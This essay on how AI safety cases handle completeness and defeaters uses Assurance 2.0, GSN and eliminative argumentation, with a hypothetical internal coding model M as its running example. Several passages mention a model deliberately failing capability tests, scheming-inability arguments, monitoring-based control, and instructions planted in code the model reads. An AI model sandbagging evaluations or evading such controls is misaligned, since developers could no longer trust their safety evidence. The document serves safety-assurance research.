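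A list of claims can also be complete in one respect but not in another. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an electrician who has installed a light. The argument is that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order, with a side claim that these are the only cases to consider. This may well be a complete list of parts, but the argument covers only the present, and the bulb might wear out next week.

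### Proposed remedies and how each can fail

A safety case can avoid listing every route to severe harm by showing that M lacks an ability that all of them require. But it must then establish that every route requires that ability, including routes nobody has thought of, and a single exception would make this claim false. Google DeepMind argued this way about stealth and situational awareness. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 as a counterexample, since one faulty update did enormous damage without any stealth.

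It is hard to find an ability that M lacks and that every route needs. The abilities that nearly every route needs are general ones, such as writing text that other people or programs act on, and the company is deploying M because it has them. M may lack some specialised abilities, such as finding new weaknesses in well-defended networks, but plenty of routes don't need those, including the tenth, which only required M to write one mistaken sentence.

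The company can limit where M's actions have effects instead of trying to predict everything M might do. Bloomfield and Rushby describe *viability domains*, regions of operation in which a system stays safe, with separate guards to keep it inside them. In a nuclear plant, the guards enforce limits on pressure, temperature, flux and flow, which doesn't require detailed sensing of the core. For M, the company could allow access to only three code repositories, block the internet and prevent other AI tools from reading anything M writes until a person has approved it. The last rule would probably have blocked the tenth route, even though nobody had thought of that route.

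This remedy fails if M can leave the permitted region without anyone noticing, or if severe harm is possible inside it. Barrett and colleagues recorded the first problem as an open doubt. Their fictional company restricts its safety and cybersecurity teams' use of the coding agent, but forbidden use might go undetected. Ruling out severe harm inside the region is harder for a language model than for a reactor. Operators can measure a reactor's pressure and know how it relates to danger, but the company has no similar measure for the content of M's advice, which reaches engineers through a channel the company has to leave open. Restrictions also make M less useful, so the company will have an incentive to relax them.

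**Systematic hazard analysis.** STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding out how a system can become unsafe even when every component works as designed. Mylius applied it to an AI agent doing research inside its developer's company. The analyst starts with the losses that stakeholders want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what directs each process and what feedback comes back. For every control action in the diagram, the analyst asks whether a hazard could arise in four situations:

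- nobody takes the action;
- somebody takes it and it causes a hazard;
- it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order;
- it lasts too long or stops too soon.

The final stage is to work out what could bring each unsafe action about.

This turns a vague search into a finite one. If M's setting has twelve control actions, the analyst has 48 questions to answer, and a reviewer can see which are still unanswered. One question is whether the release tool could publish software at the wrong time, such as before the safety check. Asking how that might happen could lead the analyst to M's sentence in the documentation.

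It will do so only if the diagram shows that the release tool reads the documentation. STPA is complete relative to its inputs, which are also lists. Mylius took 18 hazards from an assumed threat model and followed up one of them as a demonstration. If the list of losses is too short, or the diagram omits a connection that exists in the company, the analyst can answer all 48 questions and still miss a route.

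The evidence that STPA finds more than other methods is suggestive. Mylius identified causes that an existing sketch of a safety case had not made explicit, such as managers who delay a shutdown because they want the research finished. But the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so this is not a fair comparison of methods. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned reliability, and the engineers knew the system well enough to draw a realistic diagram of it. M's company could draw one of its own network, but it would be harder to diagram what happens inside M.

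An author who cannot support the side claim that the list is complete can write "something missing here" in its place, a reminder that Bloomfield and Rushby suggest for drafts. This fails if the reminder is still there when the company has to decide whether to deploy, because it doesn't show how much is missing.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) raises a similar difficulty in a checklist, which has an entry for "completeness uncertainty" and includes the question of whether the case acknowledges that some risks are inherently unpredictable. An author could truthfully answer yes whether they had thought about the risks for an hour or a year. The checklist also suggests including at least one threat that nobody discusses in the literature, which is more demanding because the author has to look for one.

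**Accepting the gap as a residual risk.** The company can also decide that the remaining doubt is tolerable. Bloomfield and colleagues allow this if the author justifies the decision by considering both the likelihood and the impact of the harm. The company can't directly estimate either one for an unlisted route, but it can sometimes limit the impact of a whole class of routes. For example, keeping backups that M cannot reach limits the damage from any route that ends in deleted data. Acceptance fails where no such limit exists, as when M helps an employee build a cyberweapon that then leaves the company.

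Barrett and colleagues show another problem with acceptance. Their top claim depends on a side claim that the team has identified all the residual risks, which is a claim that a list is complete. They left open a doubt about this side claim, which is that continued use of the coding agent might change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. They rated the doubt high in severity and judged that neither more evidence nor better arguments could resolve it.

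The most defensible plan for M seems to be to restrict the setting first, then run the hazard analysis on the smaller system that results. The company would then accept a residual risk only where it can limit the damage. This makes the top claim depend less on the company having thought of everything, at least until M's abilities or uses change after approval, but it doesn't prove that the list is complete.

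### The record in aviation

Experience with aircraft suggests that incomplete lists are a source of accidents, even where engineers understand the technology well. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers developing a critical system start by describing its environment and what the system must do. They then analyse hazards, write safety requirements and check that the requirements address every hazard, which is called *requirements validation*. They specify how the system will work only after this step, then build it and verify that it meets the requirements. An assurance case brings all of this together.

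According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident to a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification. Investigators have attributed all such accidents to failures of requirements validation, which may result from a missed hazard, a poor description of the environment or wider organisational failures. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which involved MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. The engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor. Better evidence that the software met its requirements would not have helped, because the requirements themselves were flawed.

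For M, this means spending at least as much effort on finding new routes to harm as on testing the ones already listed. Even a mathematical proof that M met its safety specification would not make the list of hazards more complete. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar criticism of "guaranteed safe" AI, a research programme that aims to provide quantitative guarantees using a safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier. They think it covers three of the eight steps of critical systems engineering and leaves out hazard analysis and requirements validation.

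Verification rarely fails in aviation partly because the industry does it slowly, expensively and well. Nobody can verify a frontier model to that standard, so an AI developer could have accidents from failed verification as well as from missed hazards. The aviation record is therefore no reason to think that testing matters less for M than hazard analysis does.

Finding the hazards is also harder for a general-purpose model. Aircraft engineers know that their software will fly a particular aircraft with trained pilots, and the US aviation regulator certifies software only as part of a specific aircraft, engine or propeller. A foundation model is a component of many applications that its developer may never see. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the developers of those applications must do the early steps, from describing the environment to validating the requirements.

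M is closer to the aircraft than most frontier models, because its developer is also its user. The company can find out who uses M, what M can reach and which programs read its output. If the company sold M to the public, it would lose most of that knowledge, and the safety case for internal use would not transfer. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking which general claims about a foundation model would be most useful to people who build on it. The engineers who set up the release tool, for instance, needed to know how reliably the model inside it distinguishes an instruction from a passing remark.

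## What a defeater is and how it changes the status of a claim

A defeater can target a claim, an item of evidence or a step of an argument. Take the claim that Model M cannot get past the access controls, which the company supports with a report that M failed all 40 access-control tasks. A critic could attack this in three ways:

- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. For example, an engineer finds a log from the pilot in which M read a folder that the controls should have closed to it.
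- An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. Perhaps the grading script counted every crashed run as a failure by M.
- An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion doesn't follow, even if the evidence is accurate. M did fail all 40 tasks, but the testers wrote poor prompts or M held back.

These defeaters need different repairs. After finding the log, the company has to fix the controls or withdraw the claim. If the script was faulty, the company can correct it and rerun the tests. But repeating the same 40 tasks with the same prompts would not address the undercutting defeater.

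Google DeepMind's published safety case faced an undercutting defeater of this sort. Google DeepMind argued that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that a model with stealth alone could still cause such harm, because its prompt might contain the information it needs. Even perfect tests of situational awareness would not answer this objection.

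### Where the idea comes from

The terms "rebutting" and "undercutting" come from the philosopher John Pollock. *Justification and Defeat* distinguishes conclusive reasons, which logically entail their conclusions, from *prima facie* reasons, which only create a presumption in their favour. Only prima facie reasons can be defeated. Pollock's standard example of undercutting is an object that looks red under a red light. The light removes the reason to believe that the object is red, but gives no reason to believe that it isn't, since red objects also look red in red light.

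*Pollock's Conception of Defeasible Reasoning and the Criticism of Arguments* (2020) argues that these two kinds omit some important ways of attacking an argument. A safety case clearly has to allow for undermining as well, because so much of it rests on test reports that could be wrong.

Philosophers also disagree about how undercutting works. Scott Sturgeon argued that an undercutting defeater works only if the person also has a belief about what the original belief is based on, whereas a rebutting defeater works alone. Casullo (2018) rejects this in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*. The dispute matters less for a safety case because its diagram records what each claim is based on.

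Pollock's distinction raises a puzzle about Assurance 2.0, which asks for deductive steps. If the premises entail the conclusion, nobody can undercut the step. A critic can instead deny that the step is deductive or attack the side claim that was supposed to make it so. Suppose the author has written down the side claim "the tests drew out M's full ability". The doubt about poor prompts is then a reason to think this claim is false, so it rebuts a claim that a reviewer can point to.

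People who sort defeaters this way still have to work out where to look for them. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, 2025) describes that search as unstructured and offers seven broad categories, derived from real defeaters, as a first step towards standardising it.

### Indefeasible confidence

Assurance 2.0 takes its standard for a finished case from the philosophy of knowledge. Philosophers long defined knowledge as justified true belief. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) retells a counterexample that Bertrand Russell published in 1912. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is justified and true, yet she doesn't seem to know the time.

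The company could be in Alice's position. If the grading script recorded a failure whatever M did, and M happened to be unable to get past the controls, the claim would be true and the company would have a report supporting it. But the company would have had the same report even if M had got past the controls every time.

One response was to require that nothing defeats the justification. Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed in 1969 that "nonbasic knowledge is undefeated justified true belief", as quoted in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson's "Knowledge"*. Nonbasic knowledge is knowledge that depends on other statements. Alice's belief fails this test because a true statement she is unaware of, that the clock has stopped, defeats her justification.

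A defeater can itself be defeated. In a well-known example, a witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother says that he is away and that his identical twin was in the library, which would be a reason to doubt that the thief was Tom. But she has dementia, and there is no twin. So the requirement must be that no defeater is left undefeated.

Rushby adapts this for engineers, who can't know every truth that might count against their case. A case is justified indefeasibly when no new information would cause people to retract their belief in it or, more realistically, when they can't imagine any information that would. This is a weaker standard than Lehrer and Paxson's, because it depends on what the people looking for defeaters can imagine. Before anyone thought of the release tool that reads M's documentation, the company could sincerely have called its case indefeasible.

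### Exploratory and exact defeaters

Bloomfield and colleagues use "doubt" for any concern about a safety case. A reviewer records it in a node that points to the suspect part of the diagram, in wording as vague as "I think there is something wrong here" if need be. A doubt is a defeater that nobody has investigated yet. Investigating it means building a *subcase*, a small argument beneath the defeater meant to show whether it is true.

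If the subcase refutes the defeater, the original argument stands. If the subcase sustains it, the author has to either change the argument, and possibly the system, or accept the defeater as a residual risk, which is allowed only if the flaw is insignificant. After a change, the author can mark the defeater as addressed and keep it as a comment, so that a later reviewer with the same worry finds the answer.

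Most defeaters are *exploratory*, meaning that they comment on the main argument. An exploratory defeater doesn't have to contradict the claim it challenges. For example, "The network diagram is two months old" can challenge the claim that M has no other way to affect anything, but only if somebody judges that the diagram's age matters.

An *exact* defeater is the negation of the claim it points to, and it forms a step in the reasoning. The claim is true if and only if the defeater is false. An author can build a whole case this way, a method called eliminative argumentation.

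### Three values and how they spread

Bloomfield and colleagues assign every claim the value *true*, *false* or *unsupported*. A claim is unsupported when the argument for it is incomplete or under challenge. The values spread from the bottom of the diagram to the top by fixed rules.

| Part of the case | Rule |
|---|---|
| Assumption | True |
| Claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported |
| Claim stating what an item of evidence is | True if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
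| Claim supported by smaller claims | True if all of them and the side claim are true, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim targeted by an exploratory defeater | Unaffected if the defeater is false, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim targeted by an exact defeater | The opposite of the defeater's value, or unsupported if the defeater is unsupported |
| Defeater accepted as a residual risk | False |

A defeater that points to a step or an item of evidence affects the claim directly above that step or item. A special rule applies to the claim about what the evidence *means*, which can be true, unsupported or false depending on how strongly the evidence favours it.

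Let T be the top claim for M, and let C₁, C₂ and C₃ be the claims that M's commands, code and text for employees, respectively, will not cause severe harm. The side claim W is that M has no other way to affect anything. Suppose evidence supports C₁, C₂ and C₃, and the design of the company's network supports W. All five claims, including T, are true.

A reviewer now attaches a doubt D to W: "another program may act on text that M writes". Nobody has investigated it, so the values become

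D unsupported → W unsupported → T unsupported.

C₁, C₂ and C₃ are still true, but they can't establish T without W.

The company makes an inventory of the programs that read M's output and discovers the release tool. D is now true. W and T remain unsupported, so the top of the diagram looks the same as before, but the company has a different job to do. It has to change the system, where previously it had to investigate. It stops the release tool from reading anything M has written, repeats the inventory and finds no other such program. This supports an exact defeater of D, which can be called N: "no other program acts on text that M writes". The new values are

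N true → D false → W true → T true.

Refuting D only restores T to the value it had before the reviewer's challenge. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* leaves open whether surviving a challenge should also make people more confident in a claim.

The refutation can be challenged too. Suppose a second reviewer attaches a doubt E to N, saying that the inventory left out small scripts on engineers' laptops. Then

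E unsupported → N unsupported → D unsupported → W unsupported → T unsupported.

One question about laptops has reopened the whole case. A second-level doubt like E is useful because it raises a new concern. If the company had answered D only by saying it was false, it would have been restating W.

Pollock's own rules have a similar structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Pollock's System*, a conclusion counts as undefeated only if everything it immediately rests on is undefeated and all its defeaters are defeated. Pollock's system is meant to determine what someone should believe while reasons conflict, whereas in Assurance 2.0 defeaters are temporary, and the values show which parts of an unfinished case are still contested.

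### Why a false claim doesn't make its parent false

When one of the smaller claims turns out to be false, the larger claim becomes unsupported, but it may still be true. C₁, for example, rests on the claims that M cannot get past the access controls (A) and that nothing it does within them will contribute to severe harm (B). Suppose a red team shows that A is false. M's commands might still not cause severe harm, because M might never try to get past the controls, or the monitoring might catch it in time. According to the argument, C₁ is true *if* A and B are true. Inferring that C₁ is false because A is false would be a fallacy called *denying the antecedent*, after the logician's name for the "if" part of a conditional.

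M's top claim is a special case because if M's code causes severe harm, then using M has caused severe harm, so T is false whenever C₂ is. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a false smaller claim makes the larger claim false when the smaller claims together are equivalent to the larger one. Their software still marks the larger claim as unsupported rather than false, because it doesn't interpret the wording of claims, and they advise authors to use an exact defeater instead.

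An unsupported top claim blocks deployment just as a false one would, because the burden of proof is on the developer. But an executive who sees only that the top claim is "unsupported" can't tell whether a test report is missing or there is proof of danger, and needs to see the values of the claims below it.

### How GSN handles challenges

GSN has had a notation for defeaters since 2021. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) describes a dashed arrow for a challenge and a cross for anything a challenge has defeated. The arrow starts from a claim or an item of evidence and can point to any element of the diagram or to a line between elements. The working group connects the change with Charles Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases. Haddon-Cave led the inquiry into the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft.

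This *dialectic extension* has no "unsupported" value and no rules for how doubt spreads from one claim to another. Bloomfield and colleagues report that, under the GSN standard, the effect of a defeat on the rest of the argument is "a matter for expert judgement", and the author will probably redraw the argument. If a reviewer drew a GSN challenge to the side claim in M's case, the top claim would look the same, and the author would decide how to respond.

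Leaving this to experts has some advantages. An expert may see that a doubt affects only a trivial part of the case, whereas the Assurance 2.0 rules are based on the assumption that a true defeater defeats its target. Bloomfield and colleagues also concede that any rule for spreading doubt can be disputed. Their rules spread doubt only upward, but if the company had defined "severe harm" badly, the claims *below* the definition would also be suspect, because they would address the wrong question.

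Assurance 2.0's fixed rules still seem better for a developer assessing its own model. Under GSN, an author can leave a challenge in the diagram unanswered. Under Assurance 2.0, the top claim stays unsupported until somebody refutes the doubt, repairs the case or signs a statement accepting the risk, and a reviewer can inspect what they did.

### Would one open doubt block every frontier model?

One objection is that no frontier model could pass, because under the rules a single open doubt can block the top claim, and someone can always doubt that the testers found everything a model can do.

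An experiment in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests that the worry is realistic. Goemans and colleagues' safety case template for cyberattacks lists eight defeaters, such as the possibility that developers have incentives not to shut a system down. A panel of copies of a small language model estimated how likely each defeater was to hold. For seven of the eight, the estimates ranged from 62% to 73%. These figures deserve little weight, and further work might remove most of the defeaters, but a template with eight serious doubts would start far from "true".

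Rushby answers part of the objection by arguing that some imperfections are a matter of degree. All testing is incomplete, for example, and a developer can manage this by testing more or adding other evidence. Rushby calls this *graduated* defeat and contrasts it with *noetic* defeat, where something wrong or missing undermines the whole basis of the evidence. Only noetic defeaters have to be eliminated. Running 40 tasks instead of 400 is a graduated weakness in M's tests. If M was deliberately failing them, the weakness is noetic, and 400 tasks would be no better than 40. Many of the most worrying doubts about frontier models are noetic.

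Rushby also expects a good case to discourage nuisance objections, since a nearly finished case will already answer most of them. This is plausible for an aircraft, where reviewers have raised the same concerns for decades, but less so for a frontier model, where the case may have no answer to a new objection.

Sometimes the developer can change the argument so that it no longer depends on the doubtful claim. Barrett and colleagues left several defeaters open in their robotics company's case and warn against treating them as evidence that the case will fail. One of these is that an AI might use strategies with no human counterpart, so that comparing it with human performance would understate the risk. They had no alternative threshold to offer. This doubt would defeat an argument based on inability alone, but their case relies mainly on controls, and they see strong reasons for removing the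 inability branch. Under the three-valued rules, removing it could be necessary, because if the top claim requires both branches, an open doubt about inability blocks that claim however good the controls are.

The remaining way to close the case is to accept a doubt as a residual risk. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that indefeasible confidence allows doubts to remain if people have identified them and are confident that they will not change the decision. For each remaining doubt, the case's author considers how likely it is that accepting it was a mistake, and the worst that could then happen. The combined risk must be below a threshold of concern.

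Bloomfield and Rushby define four levels of doubt. A *significant* doubt is above the threshold on its own, so the author must eliminate or mitigate it. A *minor* doubt is below the threshold, but many such doubts together might exceed it; in their words, "10 might be OK, but not 100". Minor doubts are *manageable* if their number and total severity stay below the threshold. Doubts are *negligible* if even many of the same kind pose little risk together, as with warnings about programming style. Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain at the final assessment.

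If the scripts on the engineers' laptops can't publish software or reach any important data, the company could reasonably accept doubt E as minor. E then counts as false, so N, W and T become true again.

The company couldn't treat the doubt about M's hidden abilities the same way. If M can do much more than the tests showed, the worst outcome is severe harm, and the company has no good estimate of how likely that is. The doubt remains significant until the company restricts M enough to limit the damage or finds better evidence. So the rule would block a model whose safety depended on an untestable claim about what it can't do, but not every frontier model, which seems right.

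### What stops developers from accepting too much

In the logic of the case, accepting a doubt has the same effect as refuting it. A company that is late for a launch could reclassify a significant doubt as minor, and the top claim would change from unsupported to true without anyone learning anything about the model.

The limit on accumulation helps, because an author can't accept a hundred small doubts one at a time. But Assurance 2.0 doesn't set the threshold, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* finds that it provides no method for assessing the risk either. The paper considers a claim that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days: one day to detect it, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. Suppose there is a residual doubt about whether monitoring would notice the attack in one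 day. To accept that doubt, somebody has to estimate how likely and how harmful an unnoticed attack would be. But the developer relies on monitoring because nobody can describe such attacks in advance. The paper suggests arguing instead that the surrounding systems are resilient enough to withstand them.

Good records make the abuse of defeaters easier to detect. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form that records each defeater's severity, the reasons for including or dismissing it, and the assumptions behind that judgement. If an assumption proves wrong, a reviewer knows which decision to reopen. The paper also warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a case look more rigorous than it is. An author could fill a diagram with easy doubts and refute them all, so the number of refuted defeaters is a poor measure of quality.

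A written reason is useful only if someone with no stake in releasing the system reads it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends challenges from the team, then from colleagues who didn't work on the case, and finally from outsiders. It cites an external review that found a risk of inadvertent launch in a missile defence system. A person involved attributed this partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

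The most useful safeguard for M would be for someone outside the project to set the threshold before anyone lists the doubts. If the team sets it afterwards, it will know which threshold lets M through.

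## Eliminative argumentation: supporting a claim by refuting the reasons against it

In *eliminative argumentation*, the author lists the reasons why a claim C could be false (its defeaters), refutes each one, and concludes that C is true because the list is complete. The refutations make up the argument for C, whereas defeaters usually challenge an existing argument.

The main reason to use eliminative argumentation is to resist confirmation bias. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) cites the Nimrod inquiry, which found that everyone involved in the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years.

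### From Bacon to a medical keypad

In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed establishing a scientific theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false, a method now known as eliminative induction. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later added a measure of support. If people have identified n reasons to doubt a hypothesis and removed i of them, its *Baconian probability* is i out of n. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, applied both ideas to assurance cases. Its reasons for doubt are the rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeaters described above.

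A later paper, *Eliminative Induction* by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, works through the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. Two findings would rebut it: experts spot an ambiguous marking, or users make errors because of one. The manufacturer has a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors, and an ordinary safety case could stop there. The paper goes on to replace the two general doubts with six specific ones about this evidence. The reviewers may have looked at an old design or followed a poor process. The logs may be inaccurate, there may have been too few trials, and the users or the conditions may have been untypical. In the example, the doubts about the users and the conditions are still open.

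In eliminative argumentation, an author stops refining a doubt when the answer is so obvious that further questions would not be credible. A successful test counts for nothing until someone states which doubt it removes. Oddly, this means that if 15,000 tests without a failure have eliminated a doubt, another 15,000 add no confidence. An author who thinks the extra tests are worth something has to write down a more demanding doubt for them to remove.

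### "And" on one side, "or" on the other

The claim that M's commands will not cause severe harm (C₁) rested on two smaller claims. One was that M cannot get past the access controls (A), and the other that nothing it does within them will contribute to severe harm (B). The positive argument is

(A and B) implies C₁.

The same statement, turned round, is

not C₁ implies (not A or not B).

If M's commands do cause severe harm, then M either got past the controls or contributed to the harm while staying within them. The "and" becomes an "or" by De Morgan's law, which says that denying "A and B" is the same as asserting "not A or not B". Bloomfield and colleagues added a separate "or" decomposition to their software for this purpose, and say they have almost never needed one in a positive argument.

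To refute "not A or not B", a developer has to refute both parts, so this is no easier than establishing both A and B.

The reverse implication, "(not A or not B) implies not C₁", doesn't follow from the positive argument, because inferring it would be denying the antecedent. Bloomfield and colleagues write their own example in this direction but warn that it needs careful justification. Establishing C₁ doesn't require the reverse implication. A doubt can belong on the list even if it wouldn't make C₁ false on its own, as long as C₁ could be false only if something on the list were true.

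### What "five out of eight" means

Goodenough and colleagues write the Baconian count as i|n and read it as "i out of n". Suppose M's developer lists eight doubts about the claim that M cannot get past the access controls, and refutes five of them, so the count is 5|8. A new reviewer then adds two doubts, that the test copy of the controls may be out of date and that M may do better with more time. The count is now 5|10, although neither M nor the evidence has changed.

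These figures show how many of the known doubts somebody has dealt with. Goodenough and colleagues reject reading them as probabilities, which would suggest that the claim has become less likely, from 62.5% to 50%. They explain the difference with a small program made of four blocks of code, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error that any run through the block would expose. Before any testing, the probability that the program has no such error is 0.999⁴, or about 0.996. One successful run through three of the blocks raises it only to 0.999, while the Baconian count goes from 0|4 to 3|4. Similarly, a count of 0|8 would not mean that M can get past the controls, and 8|8 would not make it certain that M can't.

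On this reading, the fall from 5|8 to 5|10 gives a more accurate picture of the argument. Both new doubts already applied before the reviewer wrote them down, and the company now knows it has five questions to answer instead of three.

The count is misleading when used as a score. Goodenough and colleagues show that the same test of the same program gives 3|4 if the author argues over blocks and 1|2 if the author argues over paths through the code, with one doubt left either way. They conclude that nobody should compare counts from different arguments. A manager who wanted a better figure for M could discourage people from raising doubts, or add forty trivial doubts that are easy to refute, which would turn 5|10 into 45|50. A grave doubt counts the same as a mild one, a problem that the 2012 report leaves to later work. An unexamined doubt also counts the same as a confirmed one.

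By the time of the keypad example, Goodenough and colleagues had come to think that the denominator was "not so interesting" and that the remaining doubts mattered more. This solves the problem of the forty trivial doubts, since five doubts remain with or without them. But the number remaining also depends on wording, because "the users or the conditions were untypical" could be counted as one doubt or two. Whoever decides about M would learn more from reading the remaining doubts than from counting them.

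In a later paper, Diemert and colleagues, who include two of the three original authors, rate confidence as unknown, low, moderate or high. In their example, code inspection and unit tests together give moderate confidence that a sorting routine has no defect, and a formal proof would raise this to high. They also prefer the term "resolving" a doubt, meaning reducing it to an acceptable level, because engineers often can't eliminate it completely.

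### The list of doubts can be incomplete too

An argument that starts from doubts still has a completeness problem, even though its author no longer claims to have covered every part of the system. According to Diemert and colleagues, listing doubts only shifts the question to "Have all doubts been identified?" By the definition in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015), an eliminative argument "identifies all sources of doubt". The 2012 report had already conceded that nobody will ever identify every potential defeater, just as no hazard analysis is likely to find every hazard, so nobody could finish an eliminative argument if that definition were taken literally.

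In practice, authors include the problem in the case as a doubt. In the keypad example, one doubt is that the designers have not identified all the relevant design errors. Diemert and colleagues suggest answering this doubt by pointing to experienced people and a systematic method, then accepting what is left as a residual doubt. Authors defend a list of hazards in much the same way. If M's developer had turned its nine routes to severe harm into nine doubts and refuted them all, it would still have missed the release tool that treats M's documentation as instructions.

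Eliminative argumentation does change where people look for problems. A hazard list covers M and its surroundings, but an eliminative case also requires looking for doubts about each piece of evidence and each inference. This includes questioning the grading script and the testers' prompts, which a hazard list could easily omit. People may also give different answers when asked to find a failure rather than a confirmation.

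### Experience in industry

The clearest example comes from BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, reports that the company wrote six assurance cases for the product between 2010 and 2016, all of which satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification it used eliminative argument and found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. Some were trivial, but others took longer to fix, and the company had to submit thirteen requests to its certification body for more time.

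One problem concerned a rule that programmers must publish the results of an automated code check whenever they submit a change for review. In earlier years the staff said they followed the rule, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported this. In 2018 somebody asked whether they could think of a time when they had not followed it. Some programmers then said that colleagues did not always publish new results when they resubmitted a revised change. The programmers who spoke up had worried about this for some time but had never had a good opportunity to mention it.

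This is a company's account of its own work, which had no control group. Any fresh look after six similar exercises might have found something, and Hobbs concedes that ordinary audits could have caught the problems described. The code check is still good evidence for the narrower point that staff can honestly give a reassuring answer to one question and a worrying answer to its opposite.

In *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, Millet, Diemert and colleagues applied the method to the protection system for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. This system must dump the particle beams within 400 microseconds if they become unstable. Four safety engineers with no prior knowledge of the system spent about 92 working days on the case. It has 509 nodes, including 105 defeaters, and CERN's experts confirmed that ten of the defeaters exposed unmitigated risks. That is a substantial result for a system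 that skilled people had spent more than ten years developing. But nobody wrote a conventional case for comparison, and the engineers had detailed design documents, which M's developer does not have for the inside of M.

Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce published a practitioners' account of the method in 2020. Bloomfield and colleagues, who favour positive arguments, cite it as a report of successful use on real systems. Millet and colleagues add, from the same experience, that residual doubts help to explain risks to managers, regulators and customers. Diemert and Joyce work for Critical Systems Labs, which also develops the software used for the CERN case, so some of the most favourable evidence comes from people with a stake in the method.

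Practitioners have also relaxed the method's rules. In its original form, an author could not support a claim with smaller claims. Diemert and colleagues now allow this because complex claims are hard to argue otherwise. The CERN case contains more claims than defeaters.

### Categories and records of doubts

An author who is stuck can use doubts that other people have raised. Gohar's taxonomy of defeaters is based on a search of twenty years of literature, which found only six safety arguments, spread over ten papers. Two researchers coded the defeaters independently, then merged their codes into seven categories. The examples below are invented for M.

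| Category | A doubt about the case for M |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The company assumes that three months will be safe because a short pilot was |
| Context | An engineer configures M with the wrong permissions |
| Validity of evidence | The test tasks are easier than attacking the real controls |
| Requirements | The definition of severe harm leaves out harm to customers |
| Structure | All the monitoring depends on one server with no backup |
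| Adversarial | An outsider plants instructions in code that M reads |
| Uncertainty | M has an ability that nobody has thought of testing |

The last category includes "unknown unknowns". An author can mark it as covered without having found anything, so including it doesn't make a search complete. Gohar acknowledges that fixed categories may discourage people from thinking of new kinds of doubt. The taxonomy is for physical systems controlled by software, such as drones, and its examples of attacks are jamming and sabotage by people. A model that deliberately fails its tests doesn't fit easily into any one category.

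*Defeater Cards* deals with how to record a doubt once somebody has thought of it. Its sixteen criteria for good records come from a review of 46 papers, and a completed card covers who, what, when, where, why and how. A card for the release tool would name the person who raised the doubt and their expertise, the version of M, and the part of the system affected. It would also specify what should prompt another look, such as connecting a new program to the company's documentation. The researchers tried the cards in two case studies. User studies of both the cards and the taxonomy are still to come, so there is no direct evidence yet that either helps people find more defeaters or handle them better.

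### Language models as a source of doubts

Language models can suggest doubts quickly and with little effort from engineers. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (2025), Torin Viger argues that this is a relatively safe use of them. If a model invents a fact in support of a safety claim, it can create false confidence, whereas an invented doubt only makes engineers more cautious than necessary.

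Viger and collaborators had three reviewers assess 171 defeaters that a model had generated. About 52% were concrete about what the problem was, where it lay and why it mattered, and only about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. In a separate study, they had eight practitioners use the tool while developing assurance cases. The practitioners added about 32% of its suggestions to their cases. About 23% of the defeaters in that study came only from the practitioners, and about 30% only from the model.

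That last result is the most interesting for completeness because it shows that both the people and the model had missed doubts, though it doesn't show how many doubts neither found. Eight practitioners is also a small group, and a suggestion that someone found useful enough to add to a case may not have exposed a real flaw. But models have improved a great deal since this work, so the figures probably understate what a current one could contribute.

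The earlier study *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Khakzad Shahandashti, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) is now mainly of historical interest. It put 22 questions to GPT-4 Turbo, which is long out of date. Two researchers rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average rating was 1.40. The questions tested whether the model knew the notation and could make up sample defeaters, which is much easier than finding a flaw in a real case.

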